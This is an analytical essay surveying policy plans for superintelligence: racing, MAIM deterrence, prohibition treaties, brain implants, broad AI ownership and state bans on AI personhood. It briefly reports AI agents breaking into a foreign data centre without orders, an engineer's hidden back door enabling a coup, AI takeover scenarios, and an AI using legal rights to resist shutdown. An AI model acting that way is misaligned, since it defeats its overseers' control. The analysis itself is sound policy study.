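The best-known plan for a race comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm focused on AGI. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were in effect giving the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted much tighter security at the laboratories, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. He thought controlling AI much smarter than people was an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure during a rapid intelligence explosion could easily be catastrophic. He also predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence.

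Aschenbrenner's case for racing is partly about safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his argument that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment. A country can stop for six months and still finish first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a month ahead. Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime, so his plan also ends in an agreement, though largely on US terms.

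Zweibelson, writing for a military readership, argues that the United States should reach AGI one or two years ahead of its rivals, so that it has time to exploit AGI and decide how fast to go on to superintelligence. In his example, the United States reaches AGI in early 2028 and China, helped by stolen research, is three to six months behind, a lead he thinks might be too short. To secure a longer lead, he recommends immediate containment of sensitive AI technology, export controls on advanced chips, and robust sanctions and trade restrictions against China and Russia.

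Zweibelson also explains how this could end in nuclear war. A country close to AGI might be vulnerable only in the short period before it can use the technology, so a nuclear-armed rival might attack then. He thinks AGI may be the only emerging threat that some governments could see as justifying a nuclear first strike. His own advice adds to this danger, because a rival left two years behind by sanctions has less hope of catching up and more reason to attack.

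### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, and the winner could lose control of the AI. Their account of the risk of war draws on the study of earlier arms races. Governments can't count AI ability the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe that they would win a war. Faster weapons also leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear missiles.

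They do not claim that a preventive war is likely. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. But they think an attack would become much more likely if one side's leading AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the lead would bring safety. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the American government would want to spend its lead on alignment, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Winning the race might not preserve democracy either. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence,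 perhaps an engineer who has hidden a back door in it, overthrows the government that paid for it.

A race also brings superintelligence closer. Suppose it would arrive in 2034 without a race and in 2030 with one, but the race gives the winner a one-year lead. If the winner spends the whole lead on safety, superintelligence arrives in 2031, and researchers still have three years less than they would have had without a race.

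Aschenbrenner could answer that the year of work on nearly superintelligent systems would be worth more than the three years lost, because researchers would have the right systems to study and AI to help them. Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 rests on a similar point. This is a good reason to save some time for late in development, but an agreed slowdown at that stage would provide more of the same kind of time. The race plan is better only if no such agreement is possible.

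The US lead may also be too small. Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a rival plan, estimate that the United States and China are only months apart, whereas Zweibelson wants a lead of one or two years. Unless the lead grows much larger, the United States will have almost no advantage to use.

### Whether China is racing

If China isn't trying to build superintelligence first, an American race to build it could prompt China to compete. Rendall and colleagues find no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements don't suggest that it is trying to win. They attribute the story of a race mostly to American officials and companies, some of which stand to gain from it. The American government has also been inconsistent, loosening its controls on advanced chips several times and allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under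 certain conditions.

The Chinese government's public silence is only weak evidence that it has no national superintelligence programme, because a government with a secret project would also say little. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies that openly aim at superintelligence, but a company's aim doesn't show that the government has a programme. The evidence so far does not support a plan that treats a Chinese national programme as a fact.

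*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that his account helps create the dangerous world it describes. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to remove the plausible existential threats of the twentieth century. Sears believed governments mostly treated these threats as dangers to the nation, which call for military strength, and too rarely as dangers to humanity, which call for cooperation. This is a fair warning about how officials might use Aschenbrenner's essay, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about what superintelligence could do.

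### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) shares the premise that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, but rejects both a race to monopoly and a voluntary halt. It argues that an American "Manhattan Project" would be impossible to hide and would provoke China into sabotaging it or starting its own. A moratorium would also fail, it says, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

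"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try.

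Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals can see the project, damage it, and stop a limited attack from growing into a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that projects are now visible and vulnerable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn what they are doing, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

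Controlling escalation is harder. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance how they would respond to particular steps, and to allow inspections of one another's data centres. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Whether the threat would work

RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that a state which gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success would be worth 100, the project costs 5, and rivals sabotage nine attempts out of ten. An attempt is then worth 10 on average, twice its cost. On these figures, sabotage alone would deter a state only if it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

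Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival must spend time and money protecting its project, which slows it down, and it may choose less risky research methods to avoid an attack. If it refuses all transparency and builds fortifications, others learn that its intentions are hostile. These benefits come from delay and better information, so they give less support to the claim that no state would make a bid for dominance.

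A threat also needs a threshold, so that the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja set the threshold at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could act. They answer that most projections put this at months to years. But a slower process is also likely to be more gradual, with AI taking over research a few percentage points at a time. A company that had automated nine-tenths of its work might be making progress up to ten times as fast and could still truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. So even if recursion is slow enough for rivals to react, they may have no clear moment at which to do so.

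Hendrycks and Khoja reply that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. Deterrence can work with a vague threshold, but everyone knows something has happened when a cyberattack shuts down a power grid. Outsiders have no comparable event to notice when an AI company automates a little more of its research. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, could not say exactly how much its progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

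Rivals could also attack by mistake. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese data centre without orders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the Chinese government could not easily tell whether it was an accident or sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the odds of conflict, but they say this applies to any attempt to build superintelligence, not only MAIM. They are right that a race without agreed rules would carry the same risk, but the risk still means that MAIM depends on the transparency it is supposed to bring about.

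The race plan and the deterrence plan also conflict. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the laboratories from foreign states, while deterrence requires foreign states to be able to damage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet companies have good reasons to improve their security, including the risk that criminals will steal their models. To preserve deterrence, a government would have to keep thieves out of a data centre while leaving it open to sabotage by a rival.

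### Prohibition

If nobody can control superintelligence, winning the race to build it is no better than losing. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

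The statement is short and doesn't say who would judge whether its conditions had been met. The first condition, consensus, would be hard to meet. Amadori and colleagues list experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which run from Yann LeCun's 0% to Yudkowsky's 95% or more. People at both ends of that range would have to move closer together, perhaps because somebody had found a way to check an AI's goals. Until then the ban would stay in force. Its supporters would consider that prudent, though opponents would object that it made the ban permanent.

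Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with firmer terms in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All large collections of AI chips would have to be kept where an international authority could monitor them. They suggest setting the threshold for monitoring as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, because nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous. They would also forbid publishing research on more efficient AI methods. Signatories would have to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that refused to comply, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

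*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by their colleagues at MIRI, turns the idea into a draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would be monitored. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 would have to run at full speed for about two years to reach the training limit.

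*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence so that governments can build institutions able to manage it.

### Defining and checking a ban

A law against superintelligence needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone builds it. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, defines it as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. An AI that designed weapons and broke into computers better than anyone, but could not teach a class, might meet Delaney's definition and not the statement's. A developer could therefore legally build a very dangerous system under a ban that used the statement's definition. Inspectors also cannot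 test a system until someone has built it, and by then the ban has failed.

The treaty drafters avoid this problem by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure. But a fixed limit becomes weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate, after three years a training run at the MIRI draft's limit would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today, more than enough to match GPT-4. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

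Yudkowsky and Soares propose restricting research to slow this down, and the MIRI draft includes a similar ban for the same purpose. Such a restriction is also the hardest part to enforce, because a new method can fit into a short document. New methods will appear more slowly if fewer people work on AI, so a ban might still gain decades. But it isn't guaranteed to last for ever, and its supporters have to say how the time would be used. They usually suggest safety research and improvements to human intelligence.

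Verification is easier for chips than for ideas because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early work on checking the location of chips and on AI-assisted inspections is promising. It is unclear whether governments would accept inspectors. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and built its own bombs. An American proposal to ban superintelligence would meet the same suspicion if American companies kept their most advanced models while everyone else stopped.

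Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side would continue in secret if only a promise held it back. Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree, which is why their treaty includes the threat of force. Both the ban and MAIM ultimately rely on a readiness to attack data centres. The main difference is that under a ban a state also gives up its own project, which makes its threat against others easier to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues would let ordinary AI development continue on all sides, which would be easier for governments to accept but would leave everyone closer to the threshold.

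States can cooperate in some ways without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a better alignment method has reason to publish it. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

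### Where governments stand

No government with a leading AI industry has adopted a ban, and American policy is closest to the plan to win. In 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

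On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". He later chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Trump uses "super intelligence" loosely to mean AI, so the accord's title doesn't show that it deals with superintelligence in particular. The companies promised to supervise their work, but they did not promise to limit how capable their AI becomes.

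Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Axios reported that both countries had agreed to the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States says both sides accepted the term "super intelligence". China's statement, as The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". American negotiators could therefore come prepared to discuss machines that surpass humanity, while their Chinese counterparts come prepared to discuss chatbots and chip exports.

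The incident channel would help under any of the three plans. If an AI agent attacks a foreign computer without orders, its government can use the channel to say so before the other side retaliates. Neither country would have to decide first whether it wants to win a race, deter one or forbid it.

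## Plans for human enhancement and for keeping people in charge

Plans for a race or a ban address who may build superintelligence. People who expect humans to merge with AI need to bring enhancement to enough people before AI surpasses them. Opponents of succession want people in general to keep power even if every AI system obeys its owner, because rulers with obedient systems could stop needing most of the population. Supporters of succession have to work out which successors would be worth having.

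### Implant trials and a five-year horizon

Neuralink's record shows how slowly a brain implant reaches the public. Thubron (2025), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says 12 patients have used its brain interface chips*, reports that the American regulator, the FDA, refused the company's first application. The agency was worried about the lithium battery, wires moving inside the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed its first pivotal trial, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A company normally needs a pivotal trial before it can ask to sell a device.

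| Step | Date | Time since the first application |
|---|---|---|
| First application to the FDA | Early 2022 | – |
| Permission for a first study in people | May 2023 | More than a year |
| First implant | January 2024 | About 2 years |
| 12 people have implants | September 2025 | About 3½ years |
| Permission for a pivotal trial | November 2026 | Nearly 5 years |
| Permission to sell | Not yet | – |

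Neuralink has therefore taken almost as long as a short AGI timeline to get from its first application to the start of a trial for one group of patients, people with motor neurone disease. It has not announced how many people it will recruit or when the trial will end, as Cotidianul's *Elon Musk a primit undă verde pentru implantul de cip în creier* (in Romanian) notes. If the trial and the FDA's review take three more years, Neuralink could start selling the implant in late 2029. Enhancing healthy people would require new trials designed for that purpose. A company that applied today and kept to the same pace would finish in late 2034, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027.

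Other countries add further delays. Canada approved a Neuralink trial in November 2024, but the first operation there came nine months later. The technology has improved faster. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's publications, reports that the signal improved in 18 of the 20 people who followed the first patient, whose implant threads had pulled back from the brain. The number of participants has grown from 12 to more than 30 in 14 months. Even if that number doubles every year, it will not reach a million until about 2041.

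Regulators could shorten their reviews, but the dangers that worried the FDA matter more for a healthy person, who has less to gain from surgery. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, recommend brain–computer interfaces that need no surgery, so that more people would be willing to use them and could supervise AI more closely. However, the skull blurs the signals these devices pick up. Torres reports that Sam Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading, in case he dies before that is possible. Nobody knows whether a preserved brain keeps everything that uploading would need. For someone who hopes to merge with AI and expects AGI within five years, slowing AI down may be more useful than speeding up implants.

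### Rules on neural data

Devices that read the brain produce data that companies and governments might misuse. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of headsets that record brain waves, to delete the data of a former senator who had bought one.

In the United States, federal medical privacy law generally doesn't cover data from consumer headsets that read brain signals, so some states have added neural data to their own privacy laws. Colorado and California did so in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California covers signals from the whole nervous system, but Connecticut covers only those from the brain and spinal cord, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm could fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Colorado protects neural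 data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use by children, and warns employers not to use the technology to monitor productivity. UNESCO's member states have no legal duty to follow it.

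Drago and Laine worry that brain–computer interfaces would let governments read minds and perhaps eventually control them, although they expect good laws and privacy technology to make the devices beneficial overall. The American state laws offer little protection against this because they mainly regulate businesses, whereas Chile's constitution also binds the state.

None of these rules would stop enhancement from becoming compulsory in practice. If implants raised output by 20%, an employer who promoted the most productive staff would favour people with implants without ever asking who had one. People without them would gradually lose out, much as people without smartphones now struggle to use some services. Public funding would help people who couldn't afford an implant, but it could add to the pressure on anyone who didn't want one, because employers would assume that everyone could get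 it. A fair policy would therefore have to pay for implants and also protect people who refuse them.

### Why income payments may not preserve influence

Anyone who wants to prevent succession has to ask why governments and companies look after people now. Drago and Laine argue that they do so because people generate tax revenue and profits, and because people can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and may weaken the second. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of states that depend on revenue from oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

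Oman and Equatorial Guinea show that wealth alone does not determine how a state treats its people. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources and had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with oil wealth tend to build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

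A universal basic income paid from taxes on AI would depend on similar pressure. A government with autonomous drones and constant surveillance would have little reason to fear a revolt, and paying the income might put it behind a rival that spent the same money on data centres. Even voters can lose such a payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, but the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could still work for a living, but people who depended entirely on AI revenue would have much less to bargain with.

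Norway, the main counterexample, has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person. But it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research showing that states with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. This is a good reason to strengthen institutions before AI revenue arrives, but weaker evidence that they would survive afterwards, because Norway has always needed its people's work and taxes.

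### Spreading ownership

Shares are harder for a government to take away than a yearly payment, because it would have to confiscate them, whereas it can end a payment by leaving it out of the budget. Drago and Laine also want people to own AI that works for them. At first, this would mean tools that make workers more productive. Later, each person would earn an income from agents that use that person's knowledge and judgement.

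Broad ownership can disappear quickly. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of Russian industry. A plan to distribute shares in AI companies might therefore have to bar holders from selling them and give holders a vote on how the companies use their AI.

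There may also be less time than Drago and Laine expected. When they wrote, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and they calculated that it would be almost seven years before AI could reliably do month-long tasks. If the length doubles every four months, the same progress would take about four years.

Their plan would also give more people access to powerful AI, including terrorists and criminals, so they propose defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They reject plans that put AI under a single national project or global authority, including Aschenbrenner's, because whoever controlled it might never give up that power. The choice between spreading AI and centralising it depends largely on which disaster seems more likely. Their defences are probably too weak if one rogue system could kill everyone,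 but if such a system could be contained, a permanent dictatorship may be the greater danger.

### Reserving decisions and measuring influence

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has more than 900 individual signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman. It asks that people choose which decisions to delegate to AI and keep both the authority and the capacity to override it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. By contrast, Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement in 2025, although he kept formal responsibility for it.

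Giving people authority over AI is easier than making sure they can use it. A judge who has to approve 200 AI-drafted rulings in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. A law that reserved rulings for human judges would also have to limit how many each judge could approve. Officials also need to be able to manage without the AI they override. Amadori and colleagues describe the danger that AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that people cannot switch it off. Power companies and hospitals could reduce this danger by holding regular drills without AI.

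Drago and Laine suggest that governments could track, as a warning sign, the share of their revenue that comes from AI companies and their corporate customers instead of people's work. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rise towards those levels would show that a state was becoming less dependent on its citizens. The measure would not show who was making decisions, so a country would also need to test whether officials still reject bad proposals from AI.

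### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person, such as a human or a company, can hold rights and duties. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI this status or related rights, and such bans are now law in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed another such bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

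The sponsors had different reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Oklahoma's sponsor mainly wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents, and he told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A Washington legislator who objected to legal rights for a river listed AI with the weather and astronomical objects.

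Ohio's more detailed bill would bar AI from owning property, managing bank accounts, running a company or marrying, and would make its human owners or developers liable for harm, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The marriage ban is meant to stop AI from gaining a spouse's power over medical and financial decisions. The bill would also declare that AI cannot be conscious. Critics writing for News From The States object that this would use a law to settle a metaphysical question.

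Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood change little at present, because AI systems have no legal rights now. Their main effect is to prevent judges from granting personhood later. They also do little to prevent gradual succession, since an AI system could control a company without owning it if the human owner followed all its advice. Ohio's ban on AI executives addresses this problem more directly, but a human executive could still sign whatever the AI drafted.

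The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think some rights could make advanced AI safer. An agent that owned property and could make contracts would have something to lose if it broke the law. This might work for an agent with stable goals and assets that a court could seize. But an agent that could copy itself might not care if a court punished one copy, or might move its money to another copy before the court acted. Property could also help a hostile AI gain power. Copying makes voting rights especially dangerous, because a company could create millions of voters. AI Frontiers therefore prefers narrow bans, such as on voting or access to bank accounts, over a ban on all legal status.

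### When one side's precaution harms the other

Supporters of succession want research on machine consciousness and on what would make a machine's existence valuable. Daniel Faggella's standard for a worthy successor implies that handing the future to machines that felt nothing would be a disaster. Some supporters also want moral or legal standing for AI, and oppose aligning it with human values because they think AI could become morally better than people. Many people who want research or protection for AI do not want it to replace anyone. In 2024 the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, with several colleagues, asked AI companies to acknowledge that their systems might come to matter morally, look for evidence of this, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

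The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness, so the figure is mainly evidence that the question is open. Anthropic has found representations in its model that resemble emotions and influence its behaviour, but its researchers say this does not show whether the model feels anything.

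A permanent ban keeps people from giving machines power too early, but it could do great harm if some systems can suffer. Missouri's proposed law would declare all AI "non-sentient" for all purposes under state law. If a company ran a million copies of a system in distress, a court bound by that declaration could do nothing for them, however strong the evidence became. Granting broad rights too early could weaken one of the main safeguards against dangerous AI, because a system with a right to continued existence could ask a court to stop its operators from switching it off.

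The Pro-Human AI Declaration tries to avoid this conflict by asking developers not to build AI that would deserve personhood. To follow that rule, developers would need to know what makes a system deserve personhood, which would require much of the research that supporters of succession want. Those supporters would still consider the rule harmful, because it would prevent the successors they hope for from existing.

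The Regulatory Review warns that bans could discourage this research even without forbidding it. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control. Congress did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96%. The state bills on AI do not restrict research money, so their effect would probably be smaller.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by protecting conscious AIs without giving them power over people, just as laws against cruelty protect animals without letting them vote or own property. The Regulatory Review also proposes letting bans on AI personhood expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring legislators to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. On a short horizon, AGI would arrive in five years, so reconsidering the bans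 when the science changes would be more useful than waiting ten years for them to expire.

Putting expiry dates on laws that restrict AI is risky for opponents of succession. A ban on AI voting that expired in 2036, for example, would come up for renewal when legislators and their voters might rely on AI for most of their information and advice. It would be safer to make bans on AI voting and holding office permanent, and to require regular review of any law that declares AI incapable of feeling.

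## Choosing what to do when AGI may be a few years away

Governments and companies have to choose among these plans before anyone knows which account is right. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, advises governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The advice is sensible, but money and officials' time are limited and some preparations undermine others, so governments still have to decide which are worth making.

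### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking when

p × L × e > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that loss the precaution would avert, and C is the cost of the precaution. With the invented figures C = 1, L = 100 and e = 0.2, the precaution averts 20 units of loss if the harm occurs, so it is worth taking whenever p is above 5%. Two officials who put the chance of the harm at 10% and 60% should therefore both take the precaution.

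The answer changes if the precaution does harm under another account. Suppose the precaution is to move all advanced AI work into one national project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but also concentrate power in a few hands. If the project adds a 10% chance of a coup that would cost 30, its expected cost rises from 1 to 4, and the break-even probability rises from 5% to 20%. The two officials should then choose differently. If the added chance of a coup were above 63%, the project would not be worth starting even if the original harm were certain.

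A weak precaution can be worth taking if it helps against several harms. A precaution that costs 1 and averts 5% of a loss of 100 breaks even against a single harm with a probability of 20%. If it helps equally against four separate harms of that size, it breaks even when each has a probability of 5%.

The rule is much less useful when the loss is enormous. Someone who sets L at 10,000 needs a probability of only 0.05%, so almost any precaution looks worthwhile, even two that contradict each other. They also have to count the harm a precaution might do on the same scale, since a permanent dictatorship would be an enormous loss too. The rule is therefore better for comparing precautions than for proving that one is necessary.

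### Measures that look useful under most accounts

Some measures are useful under only one of the four accounts. Making developers wait before they use a new model for AI research does little good unless an intelligence explosion is possible. Faster approval of brain implants for healthy people makes sense mainly if merging with machines would let people keep up with AI. A ban on AI systems owning property matters only if they might otherwise gain power independently of people.

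Four other measures seem to help whichever account is right. One of them is to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Each of the four could also do some harm:

| Measure | Why it helps under most accounts | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Criminals and rival states can't copy a dangerous model | It protects the owner's monopoly and makes sabotage harder |
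| Independent evaluation | Outsiders learn what a model can do | The public may feel safe from dangers nobody tested |
| Incident reporting | Other developers can avoid the same failure | Sudden failures may draw attention away from a slow loss of influence |
| State expertise | Officials can judge companies' claims | A more capable state can also control its citizens better |

Security is the least neutral of the four. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the American defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. If the guidance worked well, it would weaken deterrence that relies on the threat of sabotage. But security lets a company change course by releasing a protected model later, while a theft can't be reversed.

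Which risks an evaluation reduces depends on what the evaluators look for. In the White House accord, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits" to make sure their models act as intended, according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. But a model that helped its owner rig an election would be acting as its owner intended, so such audits reduce the risk of losing control of AI but do much less about the risk of being ruled by the people who control it.

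People who hold different accounts can disagree even about how governments should build expertise. MacAskill and Moorhouse complain that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the best AI models, and want governments to relax the rules and train staff now. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment might see these changes as an early step in handing decisions to AI. Hiring experts who can check AI advice would partly address both concerns.

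### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some problems are not worth much effort now. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, searching for new drugs by older methods will help only until then. Some people who expect superintelligence apply this reasoning to everything except alignment. They argue that an aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems, while a misaligned one would take over and make them irrelevant.

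*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this view, partly because some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. Nobody could later ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI taking over by itself, since a takeover would be easier for AI working with people who already had some power than for AI acting alone.

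Other problems need early work because the chance to solve them will pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood for nearly 60 years. Institutions and treaties can take years to set up, and superintelligence might not speed up the negotiations much. Leaders also serve for years, so those whom voters and company boards choose soon may still be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

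Rivals can also make bargains now that they would refuse later. A country that doesn't know who will build superintelligence first should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once it has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that promises to share power are very hard to make credible. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, so the bargain would need safeguards that the winner could not remove, and nobody has yet designed them.

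MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology and techniques for shaping human preferences until later, because they expect both to come late in the explosion. For now, they want developers to build AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and advising on policy. Having these tools a few months sooner could matter a great deal if events were moving quickly.

Their least convincing suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it is spread over a longer time. Faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for improvement later, once AI has taken over the research. But they estimate that training efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year. One extra year of that would use up only about half an order of magnitude, out of the 13 that Davidson and colleagues think software has left. The benefit would be small, and anyone trying to pace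 AI research would lose a year.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Planners can prepare for several possible futures even if they can't predict which one will happen. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues at the research organisation RAND assume that AGI is possible and transformative, and consider who would gain power from it. They reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

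Two variables generate the scenarios. One is whether a single actor leads or several race closely, and the other is what happens to national power:

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
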